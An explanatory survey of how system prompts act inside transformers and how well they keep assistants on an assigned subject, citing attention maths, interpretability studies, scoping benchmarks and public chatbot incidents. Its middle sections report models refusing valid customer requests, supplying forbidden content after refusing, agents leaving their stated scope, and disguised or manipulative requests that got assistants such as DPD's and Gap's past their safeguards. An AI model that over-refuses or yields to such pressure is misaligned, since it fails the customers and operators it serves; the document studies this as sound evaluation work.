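Attention is where the instruction first meets the user's text, and for a single head its effect has an exact formula. At each position, the head computes a score sⱼ for every available position j. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

Aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₚ)).

Each position also supplies a vector called its value. The head's output, t, is the average of these values under the weights Aⱼ.

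*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) analyses how placing something before a text changes what the network computes. It mainly covers prefix-tuning, in which an optimiser freely chooses vectors to place before the text at every layer. A written prompt is a much more restricted special case, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to prompts.

Take a prefix of one vector with score s₀ and value v. Its weight is

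a = e^(s₀) / (e^(s₀) + e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₚ)).

The weight of every other position keeps its old numerator and gets the new, larger denominator. Each Aⱼ therefore shrinks to (1 − a)Aⱼ, and the new output is

output = a·v + (1 − a)·t.

In an invented example, three words have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a prefix takes half the total attention. For simplicity, each value is a single number.

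| Position | Value | Weight without prefix | Weight with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 4 | none | 0.5 |
| First word | 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second word | 20 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Third word | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Output of the head | | 12 | 8 |

The weights of the three words stay in the ratio 6:3:1. The output moves from 12 to 8, halfway to the prefix's value of 4. The user's words affect how far the output moves because they help determine a, but they don't affect v.

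Petrov and colleagues describe a sentence in which an attention head at "tomato" attends most to "salad". No prefix can make that head attend more to another word of the sentence than to "salad". For the cooking assistant, a prefix can only reduce the head's attention to "Python" and "recipe" by the same factor, so it cannot suppress "Python" while keeping "recipe".

A longer prefix contributes several values, and v becomes their weighted average, so in principle the direction of v can vary with the user's text. Petrov and colleagues found that it varied little with trained prefixes, because the attention to each prefix position stayed nearly constant whatever the input.

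The result is exact only if the head receives the same activations for the user's words with and without the prefix. For a written prompt, this is guaranteed only in the first layer. The result also assumes the instruction comes before the user's text. A written instruction placed after it may behave differently, because the instruction's activations then depend on that text.

### What changes in deeper layers

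By the second layer, the prefix has altered the activations for the user's words. If we leave out the MLP blocks and other details, as Petrov and colleagues do, position i now enters the second layer as xᵢ = aᵢv + (1 − aᵢ)tᵢ. The second layer scores a pair of positions by computing xᵢᵀHxⱼ, where H is a matrix of trained weights. Multiplying this out gives four terms:

score = aᵢaⱼ·vᵀHv + (1 − aᵢ)aⱼ·tᵢᵀHv + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ)·vᵀHtⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ)·tᵢᵀHtⱼ.

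The last term is the pair's score without the prefix, scaled down. The term containing vᵀHtⱼ depends on the content at position j, so it can raise the scores of some words and lower those of others. For example, an instruction about food could make "recipe" more prominent than "Python" to every head in the second layer. The fixed ratio of 6:3:1 no longer holds in that layer.

The matrix H determines how the contents of two positions jointly set the attention between them. Fine-tuning can change H, but a prefix can only change its inputs. In a model with dozens of layers, different inputs can have very large effects, so although the formula describes well how an instruction enters the computation, it is a poor guide to how much the instruction can affect the final output.

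### Old skills and new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested this in practice on very small transformers trained from scratch. They taught a model with one layer and one head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Fine-tuning all the weights then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but the best prefix they could train scored 0% on that task. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

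Another model learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Its input didn't indicate which task to do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. Adding a prefix specific to one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98% and lowered accuracy on the other three to about zero.

The model given a prefix for ascending order seemed, from its answers, to have lost its other three skills, but its weights were unchanged and a different prefix brought any of them back. Petrov and colleagues think the attention layer probably computes all four answers in parallel and stores them in different directions of the activations. The prefix would then push the activations towards a region where the MLP block outputs only one of the answers. Their evidence is that activations for different prefixes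 formed separate clusters, while activations without a prefix did not indicate which task would follow. They did not read the three unwanted answers out of the network, so the parallel computation remains a conjecture. If it is right, the instruction selects among answers the model has already computed.

Prefixes could also combine skills. In a deeper model with 40 layers, a prefix of ten vectors made the model sort the digits and then add one, a task absent from training, with 93% accuracy. The same method reached only 1% when the task was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, which requires a kind of counting that none of the four training tasks had taught. A shortage of adjustable numbers can't explain the failure, because in a four-layer model, a small change to the MLP weights solved the counting task 92% of the time, while a prefix with exactly as many adjustable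 numbers scored 0%.

One study concluded that prefixes bring out a model's existing skills better than they create new ones. Its evidence comes from toy problems, as the researchers acknowledge. A commercial model has learned so many skills that a prompt can often combine them into something that looks new.

### Can the right prompt produce any function?

Later work by the same group seems at first to contradict this. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), proves that transformers are universal in-context approximators, meaning that one model with fixed weights can approximate any function in a broad class if given a suitable prompt. The thesis concludes that, in terms of representation, prompting can be as expressive as retraining the whole model.

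Suppose the prompt, the user's message and the reply are each one token from a vocabulary of four words. There are 4⁴ = 256 possible rules for turning messages into replies, but the four possible prompts can select at most four of them. In their earlier paper, Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which the prompt can be an arbitrary vector instead of a token, and the right choice of vector selects any of the 256 rules. The vector holds the reply to every possible message, and the network looks up the one it needs.

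The two results are compatible because the universal construction doesn't change the ratios between the attention weights on the user's words. In the formula for one head, the weights on a long prefix depend on the user's text, so a weighted sum of many prefix values can approximate a complicated function of that text. Petrov's thesis attributes universality to this ability of attention to approximate smooth functions.

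The theorem also shows only what is possible with suitable weights. It doesn't show that a network trained on ordinary text has such weights, or that anybody could find and type the prompt. The sorting experiments tested particular trained networks and found that prompting could not make them compute some functions.

Even in its strongest form, universality would not give an operator a reliable way to limit a model. It would mean that for each function there is a prompt that makes the network compute it, so a network prompted to compute one function could still compute almost any other under a different prompt. In a chat product, the user writes part of the prompt and might therefore be able to elicit functions the operator meant to exclude.

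### Task vectors and shared heads

Researchers have found representations of tasks in the activations of trained language models. Suppose a prompt lists several countries, each followed by its capital, and ends with a new country. The model infers from the examples that the task is to name the capital. In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson showed that the model forms a compact representation of such a task, which they called a task vector. If a researcher records this vector in one run and inserts it into another run whose prompt contains no examples, the model performs the task on the new input. In 2024, Todd and colleagues found that a small number of attention heads carry such a representation, which they called a function vector.

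Also in 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick showed that different tasks can use many of the same attention heads and substantial parts of the same circuit. Together, these findings suggest that a task is partly a state of the activations, and that shared heads behave differently depending on that state. The findings do not show what a shared head does differently.

### The same heads under different questions

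In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (October 2026), Mohapatra and Bassett studied how an instruction changes what the network computes. Their prompts describe three nodes, here called A, B and C, and state whether each of the links A→B, B→C and A→C is present. Each prompt then asks either whether there is a path from A through B to C or whether there is a direct link from A to C. The two versions are otherwise identical, so any difference inside the network comes from the question.

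They followed three attention heads at increasing depth, H1, H2 and H3, and one site in the running total of activations near the end of the network. To measure a head's influence, they pushed its output slightly in each direction and recorded how much a later site responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the direct-link question more than doubled the influence of H1 on H3, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, while the influence of H1 on H2 went from −0.0145 to 0.001. The pattern of influence changed in all five models, which ranged from 1.5 to 14 billion weights.

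Mohapatra and Bassett also measured importance, meaning how much the model's support for the correct answer drops when a researcher replaces a site's activations with their average. Between tasks, the pattern of influence changed more than the pattern of importance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the late site was bound to dominate the importance measure and accounted for at least 97.8% of it. Among the three heads alone, influence changed more than importance in two models and less in the other two.

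The researchers got a stronger result by changing the activations at one stated fact, as if "absent" had read "present". In Gemma-2-9B, this moved the answer's score by 13 to 17 points more when the question depended on that fact than when it didn't, and in Qwen3-14B by 36 to 52 points more. A difference of 13 points multiplies the odds of an answer by more than 400,000. The prompt contained every fact in both cases, and the question largely determined whether the changed fact affected the answer.

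Next they changed the task without changing the prompt. They used two simpler questions, whether the link in Fact 1 is present and whether the link in Fact 2 is present. For each question, they averaged the activations over reference prompts in which both questions had the same answer, so that the difference between the averages would reflect the task and not the answer. Then they added that difference to the activations before layer 12, while the written question still asked about Fact 1.

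Both models switched to answering about Fact 2 on all 512 prompts where the two questions required opposite answers, counting edits in both directions. They kept the right answer on all 512 prompts where both questions had the same answer. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

After the edit, the same heads responded to different facts. The table gives the average squared change in a head's output when a fact goes from absent to present, before and after the edit.

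| Model and head | Response to Fact 1 | Response to Fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen, H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen, H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

H3 in Gemma responded about as strongly after the edit as before, but almost entirely to the other fact. Heads outside the selected set shifted too. Mohapatra and Bassett scored every head in both models from −1 to 1 for how far it had moved towards the other fact, and the median in the late layers was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. The pattern of influence among the four sites also moved closer to the one that the other written question produces, with the squared distance between them falling by 93% in Gemma and 77% in Qwen.

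No single head acted as the switch. When the researchers restored the original output of H2 or H3 and left the edit in place, they undid 0.6% to 1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer.

Finally, they tested whether knowing the task state helps predict how one head affects another. For each prompt, they pushed H2 in a few directions, recorded the change in H3, and summarised the relation as a linear map, once without the edit and once with it. Then they changed H2 in a new way, giving it the output it would have had if one fact were different, and used the maps to predict the change in H3. The map for the matching state had a mean squared error 53.6% lower than the average of the two maps in Gemma, and 5.0% lower in Qwen.

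In Gemma, the matching linear map left only about 18% of the error that comes from predicting no change in H3. In Qwen it left about 81%, so even the matching map captured little of what happened between those two heads. The task state clearly matters in both models, but this method doesn't show how it matters in Qwen.

There are other reasons for caution. The tasks are yes-or-no questions about three invented links. The researchers chose the three heads partly because those heads contributed to the answer, and they fitted and tested each map on the same prompt. Most importantly, each question requires the model to use one or two of the facts and leaves the rest irrelevant, so an instruction that forbids a subject may work differently.

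Still, the result weakens the case for applying ablation findings from one prompt to another. If a head's role depends on the task, an experiment that finds the components a model uses for programming without a system prompt may not identify the ones that matter under the cooking company's rule.

### Worked examples can remove information

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* that worked examples in a prompt make a model discard information the task doesn't need, rather than just ignore it. If a prompt consists only of "Donald Trump, label:", a model might continue with "President" when the tester wanted "Male". Cho and colleagues suggest that the model's activations for such a prompt contain information for all the possible answers.

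To test this, they trained a filter that keeps only a few directions of the activations at the last position of the prompt. Filters that kept 0.7% of the dimensions raised accuracy from near zero to a high level. The activations already contained the information for the right answer, and removing the rest was enough for the model to use it.

The researchers then removed the filter and gave the models worked examples. With eight examples in the prompt, activations in the middle and late layers concentrated in the directions that the filter had picked out. They identified attention heads that contribute to this and called them denoising heads. Some of these heads served several tasks, but most were specific to one dataset.

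Switching off the denoising heads in Llama-3.2-1B lowered average accuracy on six classification tasks from 71.0% to 55.0%, while switching off the same number of random heads lowered it only to 67.3%. The drop was proportionally larger, from 14.5% to 1.1%, when the correct label didn't appear among the examples and the model could not copy it. But in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, which is closer to what operators use, the loss in the ordinary setting was under two percentage points and not clearly larger than the loss from switching off random heads.

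Written instructions did not have this effect. Cho and colleagues tried prompts such as "Please predict the sentiment of this text:", with and without naming the permitted labels. Accuracy rose clearly, but the activations looked almost the same as with no instruction. They conclude that instructions work by a different mechanism. This is evidence against the idea that telling a model to stick to one task clears the others out of its activations.

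The evidence is too limited to support advising operators to add worked examples to every rule. Removal worked for naming a person's profession, where many people share an answer, but failed for one-to-one tasks such as naming a country's capital. The capital identifies the country, so there is nothing to discard, and no filter improved on the unfiltered model. The measurements also cover only the last position of the prompt. The user's words still have their own activations at earlier positions, and attention heads can use those again for the next token.

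### Selected parts or shared parts?

Every component of a dense model runs on every input, so an instruction can't literally select a subnetwork and leave the rest unused. There is some selection in a looser sense, because different domains rely on partly different neurons and most neurons are nearly inactive at any moment. But that evidence comes from changing the subject of the text. When Mohapatra and Bassett kept the facts the same and changed only the task, the model used the same attention heads for both tasks.

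Mixture-of-experts models run only some of their blocks for each token, so they come closest to letting an instruction select which parts of the network are used. But the router chooses blocks based on the token's activations, and a request for Python affects those activations too.

The evidence so far, mostly from small models and artificial tasks, suggests that an instruction is better described as changing how the network uses shared parts than as making it use separate ones. Both descriptions can apply to the same model, as the toy model with four skills shows. Its four heads had specialised into separate parts, but the prefix seems to have worked by choosing among their results without stopping any of them.

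An operator's rule therefore has to change how the network processes the request, token by token, since there is no separate module it can switch off. The request's words feed into the same activations. In the formula for a single head, the instruction contributes a·v and the user's text contributes (1 − a)·t. Softmax always keeps the instruction's weight, a, below 1, so the request still contributes to the head's output however strongly the head attends to the rule.

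## How well does a system prompt keep a model on its assigned subject?

Researchers can tell from a model's answers alone how often it obeys an operator's rule to stay on one subject. They call this task scoping. The model should answer requests within a chosen domain (in-domain requests) and decline all others (out-of-domain requests).

### What a scoping prompt contains

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote a system prompt for BankHelper, an invented support assistant for bank customers. The prompt first gives the assistant's role, which is to answer questions about checking balances, activating cards and everyday banking. It then lists allowed behaviour, such as explaining how to activate a card at a cash machine, and forbidden behaviour, including moving money, giving investment advice and talking about politics. Under the defence rules that follow, the assistant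 must refuse anyone who asks it to ignore its instructions, and drop an off-topic request bundled with a banking question. The prompt also supplies a one-sentence fallback reply for everything out of scope, which apologises and lists what BankHelper can help with. It ends with four sample exchanges and a summary.

A prompt like this can fail in two ways. The assistant may answer a question about virology, or it may turn away a customer who wants to freeze a lost card. Either failure is easy to prevent if the other is allowed. For example, an assistant that declines everything never leaves its subject. A useful test therefore has to measure both.

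### Twenty-one assistants and 3,351 exam questions

Lei and colleagues wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including ones for banking, travel and health care, and used them to test 20 models whose weights anyone can download. GPT-5 wrote 50 in-domain questions for each assistant, and the researchers kept only those that three human checkers all judged in-domain. The out-of-domain questions were 3,351 short items from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from astronomy to accounting.

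Each assistant received these questions both plainly and in a reworded form, in which another model disguised the question as a routine task in the assistant's own domain while keeping its meaning. Counting the English, Chinese and Hindi versions, each model received 211,113 reworded questions across the 21 assistants.

The score combines the acceptance rate A for in-domain questions with R, the average of the refusal rates for plain and reworded out-of-domain questions:

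score = 2AR / (A + R).

This is the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either rate is low. Qwen-3 235B, a large open model from Alibaba, accepted 99.05% of in-domain questions. It refused 99.32% of the plain out-of-domain questions and 28.70% of the reworded ones, so R is 64.01. Its score is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77. The table gives the English results for Qwen-3 235B and several other models, including closed models, which only their developers can run.

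| Model | In-domain accepted | Plain refused | Reworded refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
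| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |

Llama-3.3 70B scored barely above the 50 expected from random guessing. That score is a little misleading, because the model served nearly every valid customer and refused more than two thirds of the plain off-topic questions. Its poor results on the reworded questions brought the score down.

Mistral 24B had the best score among the open models in the main comparison, but it refused more than a quarter of valid questions. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests, 950 on the subject and 50 plainly off it, and the models behave as they did in the test. Mistral would refuse about 255 valid requests and answer almost none of the off-topic ones. Llama would refuse about four valid requests and answer about 15 off-topic ones. Most companies would choose Llama, even though its score is 26 points lower. The score weights acceptance and refusal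 equally, and half of the refusal rate comes from disguised questions that ordinary customers would seldom write.

The twelve models in that comparison accepted an average of 88% of valid questions and refused 70% of plain off-topic ones, but only 26% of off-topic questions reworded to disguise them. Rewording cut Qwen-3 235B's overall odds of refusal from about 146:1 to 0.4:1, a factor of roughly 360. The odds fell by a factor of about 50 for Llama-3.3 70B and 35 for GPT-5, and hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.1. Qwen's near-perfect record on plain off-topic questions was therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to disguised ones.

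The best closed models, which developers have since replaced with newer versions, did far better than the open ones. Even scores of 97 do not guarantee that a model will stay on its subject. Lei and colleagues found another rewording that got both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to answer a programming question outside the assistant's scope. Smaller closed models were much weaker. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain exam questions but refused most of the disguised ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. It may have treated plain questions as harmless and disguised ones as attempts at manipulation.

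### Language, size and reasoning

All twelve models refused reworded questions more often in Hindi than in English, although the difference was under a tenth of a percentage point for the two Gemma models. Qwen-3 235B refused 28.70% in English, 39.62% in Chinese and 61.57% in Hindi. Lei and colleagues disguised the questions in English and then translated them, which may have weakened the disguise. Some models also became more likely to refuse in general. For example, Mistral 24B accepted only 48.95% of valid questions in Hindi.

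Some of the published combined scores for those two languages don't match the paper's formula. The Chinese score for Gemma-3 12B is listed as 13.90, but its acceptance and refusal rates give about 39. Other Gemma and Phi scores have the same problem, so the separate rates are safer evidence.

Larger models did better only up to a point. Among Qwen-3 models run without written reasoning, the versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights scored 30.78 and 17.40. The 8-billion version scored 79.28, slightly above the 235-billion one, and the sizes between them scored from 65 to 72. Small models have trouble with scoping even on easier tests. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues told Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion weights to answer only science and technology questions. The prompts often made the models worse at the permitted questions and didn't reliably stop them from answering others.

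Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without reasoning before the answer, and the average score fell from 55 without reasoning to 44 with it. Reasoning lets a model compare the request with the rules first, but they suggest that it can also lead the model to justify accepting a disguised request.

The results for individual sizes suggest instead that how developers train a model to reason may matter more than whether it reasons. Reasoning lowered the score at five sizes, for example from 71.61 to 34.17 in the 32-billion-parameter model. It raised the score in the 4-billion and 30-billion models, from 50.92 to 78.74 and from 65.10 to 88.64. Alibaba had released separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions for only those two sizes. The other five used the same weights for both modes.

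### Which parts of the prompt do the work?

Lei and colleagues also built up the system prompt in eight steps, adding one part at a time. They present this as a test of length, but each step also adds a different kind of instruction. In their sample prompts, the order is introduction, role, allowed behaviour, forbidden behaviour, defence rules, fallback reply, examples and summary. The table shows the share of plain off-topic questions that three models refused at selected steps.

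| Prompt up to and including | Llama-3.3 70B | Phi-4 | Qwen-3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 18.38% | 44.36% | 29.76% |
| Allowed behaviour | 19.62% | 49.94% | 35.10% |
| Forbidden behaviour | 32.55% | 54.38% | 43.81% |
| Defence rules | 73.45% | 76.90% | 65.31% |
| Fallback reply | 84.64% | 86.83% | 74.57% |
| All eight parts | 70.69% | 83.86% | 82.29% |

Describing the role and the allowed topics did little to make models refuse off-topic requests. Refusals rose most with the defence rules, which tell the assistant to refuse such requests and stay strictly within its subject. The fallback reply raised them by roughly ten more points. The last two parts lowered refusals in Llama and raised them in Qwen. Because the parts were always added in the same order, the experiment cannot show how well the defence rules would work on their own. It does suggest that an operator should state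 in the prompt what the assistant must do with an off-topic request, since many models still answer such requests when the prompt only describes their role and topics.

Extra instructions also made some models refuse valid requests. Compared with the introduction alone, the full prompt raised Mistral 24B's refusals of reworded questions from 6.76% to 76.60%, but lowered its acceptance of valid questions from 90.57% to 71.73%. Llama's refusals of reworded questions rose only from 0.17% to 4.00%.

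### Reminders after the question

The user's words are the last text in the prompt before the model answers. Lei and colleagues suspected that this weakens the system prompt, so they tried adding a reminder after the user's question.

Two reminders were tested. The first is an instruction to forget the text above, return to the system prompt and decide whether to respond. The second is an instruction to restate the user's question in its shortest form before deciding, which should remove any wording that disguises it. Each table cell gives the share of valid questions accepted, then the share of reworded questions refused, both for questions in English.

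| Model | No reminder | Return to the policy | Restate the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% / 4.2% | 98.3% / 85.4% | 91.4% / 37.1% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6% / 24.0% | 86.2% / 96.8% | 88.6% / 73.3% |
| Phi-4 | 95.1% / 27.8% | 84.4% / 80.0% | 90.8% / 75.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% / 18.2% | 37.1% / 69.3% | 92.7% / 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% / 37.3% | 56.6% / 93.8% | 81.9% / 70.6% |
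| GPT-5 | 99.1% / 63.4% | 98.2% / 73.4% | 98.4% / 74.5% |

For Llama, the policy reminder raised the combined score by 41 points with almost no drop in valid requests accepted, and restating the question raised it by 23. But the policy reminder made Gemma and Gemini Flash-Lite reject so many valid questions that their scores fell. Mistral 24B gained nearly eight points from it in English, but in Hindi its acceptance of valid questions dropped from 66.57% to 18.57%. An operator would have to test a reminder on its own model in every language its customers use.

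It is also unclear why the reminders work. Both require the model to begin its reply with a yes or no on whether it will respond. That alone could produce much of the gain, because a model that normally starts answering immediately must first decide whether to answer. Lei and colleagues did not test the yes-or-no requirement without the rest of the reminder.

### Are exam questions a fair stand-in?

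Bank customers rarely ask multiple-choice questions about virology. Their off-topic requests are more often for a poem, some code or advice about a party, and a model might treat those differently. Testing with exam questions could overstate how well the system prompt works, because they are easy to recognise as unrelated to banking, or understate it, because instruction-tuned models have been trained extensively to answer them.

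The choice of questions adds some noise. Lei and colleagues had a small model check whether each exam question was off the subject for one randomly chosen assistant, then put the accepted questions to all 21. A nutrition question that is clearly off the subject for a bank may be borderline for a health assistant. GPT-5 was told to write all the valid questions as multiple-choice items, so Mistral may have refused some of them because the customer seemed to be setting a quiz. The human checkers also discarded any question they disagreed about, and those are probably the questions where an operator most needs to know what the model will do.

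Lei and colleagues defend using harmless questions by arguing that an assistant that answers a forbidden one has lost control and may be open to more expensive failures. They cite Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer about a policy that did not exist. The customer sued and won, and the tribunal ruled that a company owns its chatbot's output, according to the University of Sydney (2026). But the chatbot was discussing the airline's own business, so keeping it perfectly on subject would not have prevented the error.

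### Recognition or obedience?

The benchmark mixes two kinds of failure. A model that answers a disguised question may not have noticed that the question was off the subject, or it may have noticed and done as the user asked anyway. The rewordings both disguise the question and press the assistant not to refuse, so they test whether the model recognises the topic and also whether it follows the operator's instruction over the user's.

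The policy reminder does not help the model find the hidden question, yet it raised Llama's refusals from 4.2% to 85.4%. Llama could evidently recognise most of the disguised questions once prompted to check, so obedience to the user seems to explain many of its failures. The reminder that restated the question helped Llama much less. In Phi-4 the two reminders worked about equally well, so both explanations remain open for that model. A cleaner experiment would reword the questions without pressing the model to comply, and separately ask it whether each one fell within its subject.

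Rewording the questions also changed how models answered them. In an automated check, about 99% of the reworded versions kept the original content. But when five models answered the banking versions, they chose the same option as before only 73% to 77% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 12 to 14 points. The extra story evidently distracts a model even when it does answer, and may distract it from the operator's rules in the same way.

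### Requests that are partly in scope

In *Compass*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen newer models on company rules that go beyond a single list of topics. They gave the models lists of allowed and forbidden requests and used 5,920 test requests across eight industries. The models handled over 95% of the allowed requests correctly but were far weaker at refusing forbidden ones, the same imbalance that Lei and colleagues found.

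A customer may also combine an allowed request with a forbidden one, such as asking the cooking assistant to rescale a recipe and supply the Python code for doing it. The assistant should rescale the recipe but not supply the code. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 900 such requests for 30 invented companies. They specified in advance what each reply should include and what it should avoid, and counted an error if the reply got either part wrong.

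They also split the requests into versions that involved only one rule. Five models made errors on 2.42% to 4.15% of these, but on 15.89% to 49.33% of the combined requests. Among the nine models in the full comparison, GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate, at 15.89%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 18.33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an error rate of 27.00%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of 49.33%. Request length did not explain the difference, since the shortest and longest quarters of the combined requests had similar error rates.

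Many errors involved rules about order. A company may allow an answer only after the customer has passed a check, but models often answered first. Other replies included a proper refusal but then supplied the forbidden content. Testing these assistants by counting refusals would have marked such replies as correct.

Liu and colleagues designed the requests to expose mistakes, so the average error rate of 33.1% is not an estimate of what customers experience. When they had a model write test requests directly from the companies' rules, two test models erred on only 4.03% of them. But the automatic judge missed about 30% of the errors that people found, so the true rate on the difficult requests is probably higher than 33.1%.

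Combined requests are common. For the same study, people labelled 1,000 real exchanges with deployed chatbots, and 47.6% involved more than one rule. Errors were about three times as common in those exchanges as in the rest. The researchers also put 30 difficult requests to each of three public chatbots, run for the cities of Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the 90 replies wrong.

It is harder to judge whether a model stayed in scope when it acts as an agent, because it may cross the boundary at any step. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave eight models tasks with a stated scope, and they stayed within it in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 35.6 points higher on staying in scope. Across all eight models, however, the more capable ones did not consistently stay in scope more often, and some of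 the most capable strayed often. The automatic judge sometimes reported violations that had not happened, so the real percentages are probably somewhat higher.

### Assistants that left their subject in public

In January 2024 a customer who could not get help with a missing parcel asked the chatbot of DPD, a British delivery company, for a poem criticising the firm. The chatbot wrote one, then swore when the customer asked it to. It also called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world, according to *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). The exchange spread on social media, and DPD switched the chatbot off.

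Later cases involve newer models and more elaborate safeguards. The Information reported in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that a user had persuaded the shopping assistant on Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, which supplied the assistant, said the same person had tried over a dozen of its clients' assistants. According to EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra's abuse detection stopped every attempt except the one on Gap's assistant, where the safeguards were misconfigured. If Sierra's account is right, much of what kept these assistants on subject was a separate layer of software, and Gap's assistant strayed when that layer failed.

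Two other chatbots in the same report answered off-topic questions without being tricked. A journalist asked the one on the website of Glean, an AI search company, how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20 people, and it recommended two to three bottles. The chatbot of AutoRabit, which sells tools for software developers, gave advice on a first dose of magic mushrooms. The answers alone don't show whether the models had been told to stay on topic. If their system prompts only described a job, such answers are unsurprising given the results of Lei and colleagues' eight-step experiment.

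Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, stayed on its subject more reliably in informal tests. In March 2026 a user posted its correct answer to a technical question about robotics. *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports then getting Rufus to compare two kinds of computer processor, but most other attempts to get off-topic answers failed. A reader objected that comparing processors is exactly what a shopping assistant should do. Such disagreements make it hard to measure how well a model stays within its scope, because two people who read the same rule may disagree about which requests it excludes.

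*AI's Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot* (Olson, 2025) described firms that were giving up open-ended chat because users could still steer it off the subject despite the safeguards. Replacing the text box with a few buttons prevents off-topic requests, such as for a poem, but it also prevents customers from asking questions in their own words.

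## Can a model be told not to use what it knows?

A banking assistant told not to discuss virology only has to recognise the subject and refuse. Answering a forecasting researcher's question without using anything from after 2020 is harder, because the model has to give the answer it would have given if the later events had never appeared in its training data.

Researchers call an instruction to ignore everything after a given date a prompted knowledge cutoff. It is hard to follow because one event can change many other facts. A model told to ignore everything after 2018 must leave out the Covid-19 pandemic and also its effects, so it should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, not 2021, and that offices will be full in spring 2020. No prompt could list every such effect, so the instruction gives only a date, and the model has to work out which of its knowledge comes from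 after that date.

The requirement has a precise form. Let f be the forbidden fact (here, the year the Games took place), q the question, and k everything the model may still use. The model ignores the fact if the probability of each answer a satisfies

p(a | q, k, f) = p(a | q, k, f′)

for every other value f′ the fact could have had. If the Games had taken place in 2022, the model should still answer "2020" exactly as often. A model that merely avoids the true answer fails this condition, because it would avoid "2021" in one case and "2022" in the other. Ordinary tests can't check the condition directly, since a model's training data contains only one history, so most of the evidence is indirect.

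### Facts, word meanings and consequences

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, compiled 1,667 questions whose answers depend on the date. In the prompt, they told the model that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that it had never learned anything later, however obvious that information seemed. The success rates below are averages over GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B.

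| Type of question | Example | Answer under the cutoff | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fact | Who is the US president? (cutoff 2022) | Joe Biden, not Donald Trump | 82.5% |
| Changed word meaning | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff about 2010) | The ticking of a clock | 70.0% |
| Indirect consequence | When do the Tokyo Olympics take place? (cutoff 2018) | 2020, not 2021 | 19.2% |

The models usually gave the older answer when asked for the changed fact itself. But when asked about a consequence of that fact, they relied on hindsight about four times in five.

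The two higher figures come from lenient tests. Each direct question offered only the current answer and the older one, so a model could get full marks by choosing whichever option it would normally reject. For word meanings, the researchers counted any shift in the model's definition toward the older meaning as a success, so an instruction that only reworded the definition at random would pass about half the time.

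Models trained to reason at length did much better on consequences. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on about half and DeepSeek-R1 on about 70%, compared with 13% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. A reasoning model can work out from the four-year cycle that the Games were due in 2020, even though it has learned that they took place in 2021.

### Restating the cutoff before answering

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the instruction. In one version, the model first writes a sentence stating its cutoff. In a longer version, it then adds a sentence of relevant facts with their years. They tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 70B, both from 2024, and OpenAI's newer gpt-oss-120b. The table gives success rates on indirect four-option questions, where only the answer that is right under the cutoff counts.

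| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cutoff instruction | 0.505 | 0.390 | 0.616 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.251 | 0.326 | 0.612 |
| Restate the cutoff | 0.646 | 0.532 | 0.684 |
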